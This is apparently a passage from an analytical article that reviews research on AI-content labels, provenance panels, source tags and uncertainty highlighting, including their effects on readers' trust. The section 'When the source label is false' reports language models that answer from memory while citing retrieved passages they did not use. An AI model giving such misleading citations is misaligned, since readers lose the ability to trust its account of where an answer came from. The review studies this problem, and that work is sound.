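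A reader who distrusted every AI-labelled article in that sample would catch 41 of the 46 articles with a hallucination and wrongly distrust 59 of the 154 without one. That gives a d′ of about 1.5, better than the amber flag in the earlier example. An author label can therefore be informative when readers choose among texts from different authors. It doesn't help within the AI-generated group, where the 41 faulty articles and the 59 others carry the same label, and it doesn't show which claim in an article is false. Newspapers that publish AI-generated articles may also check their facts less, so AI authorship may not fully explain the higher hallucination rate. The label was less informative in the headline experiments, because humans had written some of the headlines labelled as AI-generated.

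Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which generally applies from 2 August 2026, requires providers to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system and to add machine-readable marks to generated content. Organisations that use AI must disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. These duties are meant to help people know what they are dealing with, and an organisation can meet all of them while publishing false text.

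### Showing the evidence instead of the author

Zhang and colleagues propose replacing the plain AI label with a panel that shows how much outside evidence supports a text. The panel depends on a score that they call provenance density. To calculate it, an LLM splits the text into separate factual claims, and the system runs a web search for each claim and keeps the top three results. Each result gets a weight:

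w = reputation of the website × (keyword match)³

Reputation is 1 for sites such as Wikipedia and those of governments, universities and major news agencies; 0.1 for sites such as Reddit and Quora; and 0.5 for the rest. The keyword match is the share of the claim's capitalised words that appear in the search result. Because this share is cubed, a page with half the keywords counts an eighth as much as a page with all of them.

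The system also has the model answer the question five times and checks every pair of answers for contradictions. If P is the share of pairs that contradict each other, the score is

D = (1 − P) × tanh[(1/5) × Σ (total weight of each claim's sources)^1.2]

where the sum runs over all the claims, and tanh is a function that keeps the result below 1. Take a text with five claims, each backed by one fully matching page from a reputable site. The sum is 5, and tanh(1) is 0.76. If two of the ten pairs of answers contradict each other, the score falls to 0.61.

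The formula never divides by the number of claims, so the score is not a density, despite its name. Adding five unsupported claims to the text above would leave the sum at 5, so the score would be the same even though half the text was unsupported. The keyword match is also weak evidence of support. The false claim "Brazil won the World Cup in 1998" would match perfectly with a page reporting that France beat Brazil in that year's World Cup final, because the page contains all the capitalised words in the claim.

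### The test on readers

In the experiment on readers, the researchers set the panel by hand instead of using these scores, because they wanted to know whether it would help if it were always right. The panel for accurate texts read "high" and "verified", showed all five claims as supported and named the sources, while the panel for fabricated texts showed no support.

Each of the 81 participants read three short academic summaries, on silk, matcha and quantum computing. One summary had no label, one had a banner identifying it as AI-generated, and one had the panel. Some summaries were accurate and others contained plausible but invented details, such as a "Hua Dynasty" in the history of silk. Participants rated each summary from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual).

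| Display | Accurate text | Fabricated text | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 5.78 (quantum computing) | 6.28 (silk, matcha) | −0.50 |
| AI label | 6.70 (silk, matcha) | 5.04 (quantum computing) | 1.66 |
| Evidence panel | 8.08 (silk, quantum computing) | 3.93 (matcha) | 4.15 |

Without a label, participants could not tell accurate text from fabricated text. The panel raised belief in the accurate texts and lowered it in the fabricated ones, producing a large gap. One participant wrote that the AI banner "seemed like a warning vs being informative", but accurate text scored higher with the banner than without it. Zhang and colleagues' own ratings therefore don't support their description of the banner as a crude penalty that leads people to discount accurate text.

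Comparing the banner with no label is risky because the topics differed. The only accurate text without a label was about quantum computing, and so was the only fabricated text with the banner. Suppose people rated anything on quantum computing about 1.1 points lower than the other two topics, perhaps because it was harder to follow. Correcting for this would make the gap about 0.6 both with and without the banner, so the banner would have had no effect on discrimination. The same correction would increase the panel's gap to about 4.7, so a topic difference of this kind can't explain the panel's advantage. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test every display with every topic and call for a study that does.

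The greater weakness is that the panel effectively gave participants the right answer. The experiment shows that people believe a verdict that happens to be correct, and a green tick on the accurate texts alone might have worked just as well. No participant saw a fabricated text with a high score, so the experiment didn't test whether they would notice the mistake. Zhang and colleagues treat the result as an upper limit on what the panel could achieve and say that false high scores should be tested next.

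### How far the real score is from the ideal

In a separate test, the researchers calculated real scores for 200 answers by GPT-4o mini, 41 of which a stronger model judged to be hallucinations. The score had an AUC of 0.54 for separating hallucinations from other answers, which is close to chance. The web evidence alone had an AUC of 0.47, while checking whether repeated answers contradicted each other had an AUC of 0.60. Most of the score's ability to detect hallucinations therefore came from the part that uses no outside evidence.

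A rough calculation shows what this would mean for readers. Suppose the real panel displayed either "verified" or nothing. If h is the share of accurate texts marked as verified and f the share of fabricated ones, then

AUC = (1 + h − f) / 2

An AUC of 0.535 (the unrounded figure) implies that h exceeds f by only 7 percentage points. If people's ratings depended only on the panel, as they may largely have done in the experiment, the rating gap between accurate and fabricated text would shrink from 4.15 points to about 0.3.

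Web evidence fails partly because many pages support popular misconceptions. It can also fail when the answer to a question is changing. For example, Indonesia has been moving its capital, and a search can find good support for competing answers. Accurate news may look unverified because it has few sources at first.

Zhang and colleagues see some value in this because answers about recent events scored lower on average than answers about settled knowledge (0.64 against 0.79), and the lower scores might encourage readers to be careful with news. But the answers about settled knowledge were also longer (98 words against 54). Since the formula adds up claims, length may account for some of the difference in scores.

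### Quotation, compression and inference

The evidence panel summarises a whole text, while another approach labels each sentence to show how it depends on its source. Wei, Wang and colleagues (*GenProve*, 2026) trained a model to name the supporting document and sentence for everything it writes, and to tag the relationship as quotation, compression or inference. The examples below apply the scheme to the tenant's lease.

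| Tag | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation | The sentence copies the source, with small changes at most | "The tenant may leave with two months' notice" (clause 8) |
| Compression | The sentence condenses a longer passage, or several | "The landlord pays for major repairs" (clause 5, which lists them) |
| Inference | The sentence draws a conclusion that the source supports but does not state | "You can move out on 30 June" (clause 8) |

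These tags don't indicate confidence, so they avoid the confusion in headings such as "known", "inferred" and "unsure". They also help the reader decide how to check each sentence. The tenant can compare a quotation with the original wording. For a compression, she has to look for important omissions, and for an inference, she has to judge whether the conclusion follows. The inference tag still won't direct her to clause 3, which invalidates the conclusion.

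Models are least reliable at the tag readers need most. Wei and colleagues used an LLM to score the tags from 0 to 5 against expert-checked reference answers.

| Model | Quotation | Compression | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProve | 4.43 | 2.45 | 1.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.33 | 1.09 | 0.19 |
| GPT-5 | 2.39 | 1.97 | 0.29 |

The scores for inference are very low partly because of the scoring rule. A model received 0 for a tag if the reference answer used it and the model's answer didn't, even if the model's answer was sound without it. GenProve also had the advantage of being trained on the same kind of data as the test. Finding the right document was much easier for it, with a precision of 94%. All these models are from 2025 or build on models from that year, and current ones may tag more accurately.

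The tags have not been tested on readers in a comparable way. In the human evaluation by Wei and colleagues, three experts rated the answers and the correctness of the tags for 200 test questions. The evaluation did not test whether the tags help anyone reject a wrong statement.

Either result is plausible. An inference tag could lead readers to check the sentences where a model is most likely to have gone wrong, as the red figures did in the car search. A quotation tag could lead readers to accept more wrong answers, as the coloured links to facts in the question did with students, because a quotation can be exact but come from the wrong clause. A fair test would include answers with wrong tags, since readers are unlikely to check an inference that is tagged as a quotation.

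### When the source label is false

Even a label that names a relevant document can be wrong about where the statement came from. Many AI systems search for passages, pass them to an LLM and ask it to cite them. But the LLM may answer from what it learned in training, then cite a passage that seems to fit. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) measured how often this happens.

The researchers took questions whose answers contained a number, usually a date, that also appeared in the retrieved passages. They replaced that number with a false one throughout the passages and asked the questions again. A model that gave the false number had used the passages, while one that repeated the original must have relied on memory, since the passages no longer contained it.

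In the cases that the method could classify, models answered from memory between 1.2% and 15.7% of the time. In the Qwen2.5 family, the rate was lowest for the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, and reached 13.3% for the largest one tested, with 14 billion. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion, had the highest rate, 15.7%. In the four largest models, 89% to 100% of the answers from memory carried a citation, about the same as for answers from the passages, so a citation did not show whether the model had used the source.

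The rates depend on how far the researchers moved the dates. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, moving a date by two to five years gave a rate of 4.6%, and moving it by more than a century gave 16.3%. A model that would follow a passage with a plausible date may not follow one with an absurd date, so the lower figure is probably closer to ordinary use. In about a quarter of all cases, the largest Qwen model gave both the number in the passage and the one from its training, with a warning that the source seemed wrong. This is more useful to a reader than either number alone. The experiment covered only small open models, so the results may not hold for the much larger ones behind popular chatbots.

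A false label of this kind often does no harm. If the model gives a correct date from memory and the cited page has the same date, a reader who opens the page finds support for the answer. The label does harm when the document differs from what the model gives from memory. Suppose most leases require two months' notice but the tenant's requires three. If the model answers "two months (clause 8)" from memory, the tenant gets a wrong answer with the label she has most reason to trust. She can find the error by reading the clause, but the label makes that seem unnecessary.

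Abbas and colleagues found that automatic checks did not reliably identify answers that came from the model's memory. A standard method that judges whether a passage supports a claim did no better than chance (average AUC 0.51). Comparing the model's probabilities for the disputed number with and without the passages worked better (0.79), but this mainly shows whether the fact was already in the model's memory, and the model often followed the passage even when it was.

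If missing a false label is c times as bad as flagging a sound one, a warning based on such a detector is worthwhile only when

share of flags that are right > 1 / (1 + c)

If a missed false label and a needless flag are equally bad, the 50% rule for alarms applies, and the share of the detector's flags that were correct never exceeded 45%. If a missed false label is three times as bad as a needless flag, 25% is enough, and flagging would have reduced the total harm for some of the models. That may be a fair weighting for a lease, where a needless flag takes the tenant a minute to read.

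A list of citations can also leave out sources that shaped the answer. Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, looked for these by removing one retrieved document at a time and generating the answer again. In their one worked example, the question was whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model answered correctly and cited the two right documents out of ten. By the study's measure, one of the cited documents had little influence, while seven of the eight uncited ones had a lot.

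This example is weak evidence for hidden sources. The measure runs from 0 to 1 and counts changes in wording and citations, so an answer can score high and still reach the same conclusion. The average over the ten documents was 0.97, so even the lowest must have scored at least about 0.65. Removing any document made the model rewrite most of its answer, and the document with "little" influence only had less than the others. Faizan and Alharthi did not measure influence on the other questions in their set of 7,405, so it is still unknown how often uncited documents change what an answer claims.

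## Marking some phrases and leaving others unmarked

Many tools mark only the statements they rate as doubtful. If a chatbot underlines a tenant's moving date but not her notice period, she has a reason to check the date. She may also conclude that the tool has checked the notice period and found it correct. This is an example of the implied truth effect, in which warnings on some false items make people more willing to believe the items without warnings.

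Pennycook and colleagues (2020) found the effect in research on misinformation warnings. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2026) summarises the explanation, which is that people assume unlabelled content has passed a fact check.

### How much more to believe an unmarked statement

Some extra belief is justified. Suppose a share p of an AI's statements are right, and a tool marks a share r of the wrong ones and none of the right ones. The chance that an unmarked statement is right is then

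p / [p + (1 − p)(1 − r)]

Of the earlier 100 answers, 80 are right. If the tool marks half of the 20 wrong ones, 80 of the remaining 90 are right, so an unmarked answer has an 89% chance of being right instead of 80%. A reader who thinks the tool catches 95% of errors will put that chance at 99%, and so will place too much trust in the ten wrong answers the tool missed.

One remedy is to mark the statements that the tool has checked and found right as well. If it marks a share v of the right statements in this way, the chance for an unmarked statement becomes

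p(1 − v) / [p(1 − v) + (1 − p)(1 − r)]

When v equals r, this is p. A tool that checked half of the 100 answers would put a tick on 40 and a warning on 10, and 40 of the 50 unmarked answers would be right, which is 80%, as before. Readers could then infer nothing from a missing mark, as should be the case for an unchecked answer. But the remedy works only if the ticks are reliable and readers understand that "unmarked" means "unchecked".

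If a tool assesses every statement, the absence of a warning is weak evidence that a statement is reliable, as in the car-comparison study, where red highlighting alone worked about as well as red and green together.

### Labels on AI-generated images

Höltervennhoff and colleagues studied labels that show how an image was made, not whether the post is true. In April 2025, they showed 24 simulated social media posts to 1,354 adults in the United States and the European Union. Each post had an image and a caption, and participants were asked whether they believed the main claim. Half of the images were AI-generated and half were human-made, and half of each kind came with a true claim.

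The control group saw no labels. A second group saw the label "AI-Generated" on every AI-generated image. For a third group, one in three posts was mislabelled, with some human-made images having the label and some AI-generated ones lacking it. True and false claims were equally common with both kinds of image, so the label gave no information about whether a claim was true.

The table shows how often a typical participant would believe a typical post, calculated from the coefficients of the study's statistical model. The last column combines the two groups that saw labels.

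| Image and claim | Believed without labels | Believed with labels |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated image, false claim | 16% | 14% |
| AI-generated image, true claim | 45% | 40% |
| Human-made image, false claim | 28% | 32% |
| Human-made image, true claim | 35% | 36% |

All the differences except the last were statistically significant. The labels reduced belief in false claims with AI-generated images, as lawmakers hope, but they also reduced belief in true claims with such images and increased belief in false claims with human-made ones. One of these false claims was that somebody had seen a previously unknown species in Chernobyl. Its photograph correctly had no label, because it was human-made.

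Overall, the labels made people very slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. Discrimination (d′) was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them, but the evidence for this drop is not strong (p = 0.046). The threshold for acceptance (c) was about 0.47 across all groups, which means people clearly leaned towards rejecting claims, and it did not differ significantly between people who saw labels and people who didn't. Unlike a standing warning, these labels raised belief in some posts and lowered it in others, so the changes largely cancelled out.

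Höltervennhoff and colleagues offer two explanations for the increased belief in false claims with human-made images. People may have thought that the platform labelled all false claims (an implied truth effect). Or the labels may have drawn their attention to AI fakes and away from older tricks, such as using a real photograph out of context. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Altay and Gilardi, who tested AI labels on headlines, found no such effect on unlabelled headlines.

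Relying on the label may be more sensible outside the experiment. The researchers took their posts from fact-checking sites but could not find enough true claims with AI-generated images, so they rewrote the captions of false posts to make them true. Fact-checking sites concentrate on dubious material, so this doesn't show how rare true posts with AI-generated images are elsewhere. But if AI-generated images mostly accompany false claims in real feeds, the label is some evidence about whether a claim is true, though it still wouldn't help with the Chernobyl post.

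People kept relying on labels even when some were wrong. In the group with mislabelled posts, a third of the false claims with AI-generated images had no label. People in this group were less likely to reject false claims with AI-generated images than people who saw every such image labelled. Somebody spreading misinformation could therefore gain credibility by using an AI-generated image that the labelling system misses.

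Many people suspected that some AI-generated images were unlabelled, whether or not this was true. In the group whose labels were all correct, 67% thought they had noticed unlabelled AI-generated images, nearly as many as in the group that had been shown some (72%). Even so, 76% of the people who saw labels wanted them on real platforms.

Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggest certifying authentic content as well, citing YouTube, which shows the note "Captured with a camera" when a video's metadata confirms it. This resembles the remedy of marking verified items, but it verifies the video's origin, not what anyone says about it. The Chernobyl photograph could qualify for a similar note, which might make the false claim about it more convincing.

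### Colouring every phrase

In text, a tool can colour every phrase so that none is left unmarked. Researchers at IBM tested this in two experiments, each with 104 of the company's employees (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025, *Highlight All the Phrases*). Participants saw a question, an AI answer and a source text that they were told to treat as accurate. In the first experiment, the question was which films Beyoncé had starred in and with whom. The researchers wrote the answer themselves and made about half of it wrong.

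Everyone first rated the plain answer, then the same answer in six designs. Three styles each appeared once with scores for whole phrases and once with scores for single words:

- colouring everything on a scale from red to green
- colouring only the parts that scored below 0.5 out of 1
- showing the score as a number, with a coloured underline

The researchers set the scores by hand to represent how well each part agreed with the source. The second experiment used a medical question and a human resources question. The researchers added errors to correct LLM answers and used software to score how similar each part was to the original.

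The table gives the average ratings, from 1 to 7, for the plain answer and the phrase-level designs.

| | Trust, first experiment | Trust, second experiment | Ease of checking, first experiment | Ease of checking, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 2.63 | 2.75 | 4.29 | 4.81 |
| Every phrase coloured | 3.31 | 3.67 | 4.74 | 5.03 |
| Only doubtful phrases coloured | 3.22 | 3.38 | 4.53 | 4.58 |
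| Numerical scores | 3.21 | 3.55 | 4.38 | 4.51 |

Do and colleagues recommend colouring every phrase, and their strongest evidence is that people preferred it. In the second experiment, people ranked all the designs and the plain answer from 1 (best) to 7. Colouring every phrase had an average rank of 2.56, significantly better than any other option. Phrase-level scores came next, at 3.56.

The evidence on trust and ease of checking is weaker. Participants trusted all three phrase-level designs significantly more than the plain answer, but they did not trust colouring every phrase significantly more than colouring only the doubtful ones. In the first experiment, the most trusted design coloured every word separately (3.62). Colouring every phrase made the answer seem significantly easier to check in the first experiment but not in the second.

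The rise in trust is also strange because the colours showed that much of the answer was wrong. Do and colleagues found that people who had rated the plain answer as inaccurate trusted the system more after seeing the colours, while those who had rated it as accurate trusted it less. The researchers see this as a sign that the colours helped people adjust their trust appropriately.

Some of this pattern would appear even if the colours had no effect. Ratings vary partly by chance, so people who give an unusually high or low rating tend to give one closer to the average the next time. Only 17 people in the first experiment and 13 in the second had rated the plain answer as accurate. Everyone also saw the plain answer first, so familiarity with the task could have changed their later ratings.

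These trust ratings, like those in other studies, can't show whether people became better at telling right statements from wrong ones, because participants never had to judge a particular statement. Participants also had an accurate source beside the answer and scores that the researchers had designed to be reliable. Ordinary readers can't count on having either.

### Removing doubtful content

A developer could also hide a doubtful phrase instead of marking it. *Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) compared both approaches with 148 IBM employees. Each participant read four short biographies of obscure people, written by ChatGPT. The biographies contained 34 separate facts on average, and 43% of these were wrong. Human annotators had identified the errors for an earlier dataset.

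After each biography, participants saw one of the original facts, chosen at random from the right and wrong ones, and judged whether it was correct. They could open the person's Wikipedia page, which the researchers told them to assume was accurate. At the end, they rated how trustworthy the AI was from 1 to 5.

| Version of the biography | Example | Trust | Correct judgements | Opened Wikipedia |
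|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | "He studied architecture before moving to Paris in 1950" | 3.22 | 78% | 58% |
| Wrong content in orange | The same words, with "moving to Paris in 1950" in orange | 3.23 | 66% | 37% |
| Right content in blue | The same words, with "He studied architecture" in blue | 3.31 | 78% | 60% |
| Wrong content removed | "He studied architecture [..]" | 3.87 | 86% | 59% |
| Wrong content made vague | "He studied architecture before moving to another country in the 1950s" | 3.87 | 90% | 56% |

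When the researchers removed incorrect content or made it vague, people trusted the AI significantly more than in any of the other three groups. These people also judged facts more accurately than those who saw orange highlighting, but not significantly more accurately than those who saw the plain text. The differences in how often people opened Wikipedia were not significant.

The higher trust was deserved, because these two versions contained no known errors. People also rated them as more accurate. But the groups therefore read texts of different quality. The comparison shows that people prefer a text without errors to one with errors, even when colour identifies the errors, but it doesn't show that hiding doubt is a better way to communicate it.

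The accuracy figures have a similar problem. When the researchers removed wrong content, every wrong fact participants had to judge was missing from the biography, and every right one was still there. A participant could get a perfect score by accepting whatever appeared in the text and rejecting the rest. Removing errors protects readers from them, but these results don't show that it makes people better at recognising an error that remains.

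The result for orange highlighting is harder to explain. The colours were as accurate as the annotators, so anyone who rejected the orange facts and accepted the others would have been right nearly every time. Participants were right 66% of the time, compared with 78% for plain text. The difference could be chance, since the margin of error is about 15 percentage points with groups of this size, but the highlighting clearly did not help much. Perhaps some people saw the orange text and felt less need to open Wikipedia, but didn't trust the colour enough to reject what it marked.

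A real system would have to find the errors itself. Suppose it removed 70% of the wrong facts from one of these biographies and 20% of the right ones. About four wrong facts and 15 right ones would remain, so 22% of the remaining facts would still be wrong. The implied truth effect could be particularly strong here, because a reader who sees "[..]" knows that the text has already been filtered. The reader would also lose about four right facts, whereas highlighting would leave them in the text for the reader to check and confirm.

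Do and Geyer recognise that a real system might hide correct information, and suggest letting readers uncover hidden text by moving the mouse over it. They also say that their findings don't apply to flawed AI systems or to high-stakes decisions that need human oversight. For example, a programmer may want to see the code that is likely to be wrong to fix it.

Making a statement vaguer can make it less useful. "Another country in the 1950s" is more likely to be true than "Paris in 1950" because it is less specific. The vaguer version may be enough for a casual reader of a biography, but a tenant needs to know the exact date by which her notice must arrive.

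### Errors that the model repeats

A tool can find doubtful phrases by checking whether a model's repeated answers agree, as Liu and Cohan did when they measured confidence. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *SPANUQ*, used this method to train a small detector that marks individual claims. They had a model write one main answer and 20 further answers with more randomness. Another LLM split the main answer into claims and judged whether each further answer supported, contradicted or did not mention each claim. The uncertainty of a claim was

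u = contradicting answers / (supporting answers + contradicting answers)

If three answers support a date, nine contradict it and eight don't mention it, the date's uncertainty is 9/12, or 75%. The detector learned to predict this number from the model's internal activity, so using it doesn't require the 20 extra answers.

Zhang and colleagues also had people judge whether 2,000 claims were true, and 18.6% of the claims were wrong. They report how many errors remained when they set aside the most uncertain claims. The table uses those results to show what a reader would see if a tool marked the same claims.

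| Share of claims marked | Marked claims that are wrong | Unmarked claims that are wrong | Share of all errors left unmarked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 51% | 10.5% | 45% |
| 40% | 35% | 7.9% | 25% |
| 60% | 27% | 6.3% | 14% |

This detector is useful. When it marks a fifth of the claims, about half of the marked claims are wrong, and an unmarked claim is a little over half as likely to be wrong as an average one. But nearly half of the errors are unmarked. Marking more claims catches more of these errors, but then most of the answer carries warnings, which are usually false.

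Zhang and colleagues warn that their measure, like Liu and Cohan's, cannot detect a confident error that the model repeats in every answer, so the unmarked errors are also not a random selection. Of the claims their measure rated as highly uncertain, 22.3% were factually correct.

If an unmarked claim is wrong, a reader who asks the model again will probably get the same error, because the tool misses errors that the model repeats. Checking an outside source is more reliable, but readers have less reason to do so when a claim is unmarked. Zhang and colleagues list overreliance on unmarked text among the risks of their system.

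Showing the consistency score in green for every claim would not solve this problem. A repeated error would then be green instead of plain, which might make it more convincing. Marking verified items helps only if the verification uses evidence from outside the model's own answers.

### Explaining what is doubtful

Even when a mark is in the right place, the reader still has to work out what is wrong and what to do about it. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) first asked 12 people to highlight anything that seemed uncertain in long LLM-written answers about people, events and science, and to explain why.

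The text that participants doubted ranged from a single date to a whole passage on an unfamiliar subject. Some doubts were about whether statements were consistent with each other. One person noticed that a text described something as observed in 1054 and later as first detected in 1968. Colouring phrases one at a time may miss such a conflict, because each statement can look plausible by itself. Very specific details often made participants suspicious rather than reassuring them, and so did vague explanations.

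U-Lens, the system that Mei and colleagues built from these findings, lists the doubtful parts of an answer in order of priority for checking. Each item comes with information to help the reader judge it and suggestions for what to do next. In an experiment, 18 people used both U-Lens and ordinary confidence marks, with a limited budget for checking. They checked more efficiently, divided their effort better and found the work less demanding with U-Lens.

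This is a more relevant test than asking which design people trust, because readers of long answers can't check everything. But U-Lens differed from the ordinary marks in several ways, so the benefit may have come from the order of the list or the suggested actions rather than the explanations. The sample was also small.

A ranked list could also strengthen the implied truth effect. People who have worked through every item may stop there and feel that the whole answer is safe. Researchers could test this by putting errors in passages that the system does not list and comparing how often people find them with U-Lens, with ordinary marks and with plain text.
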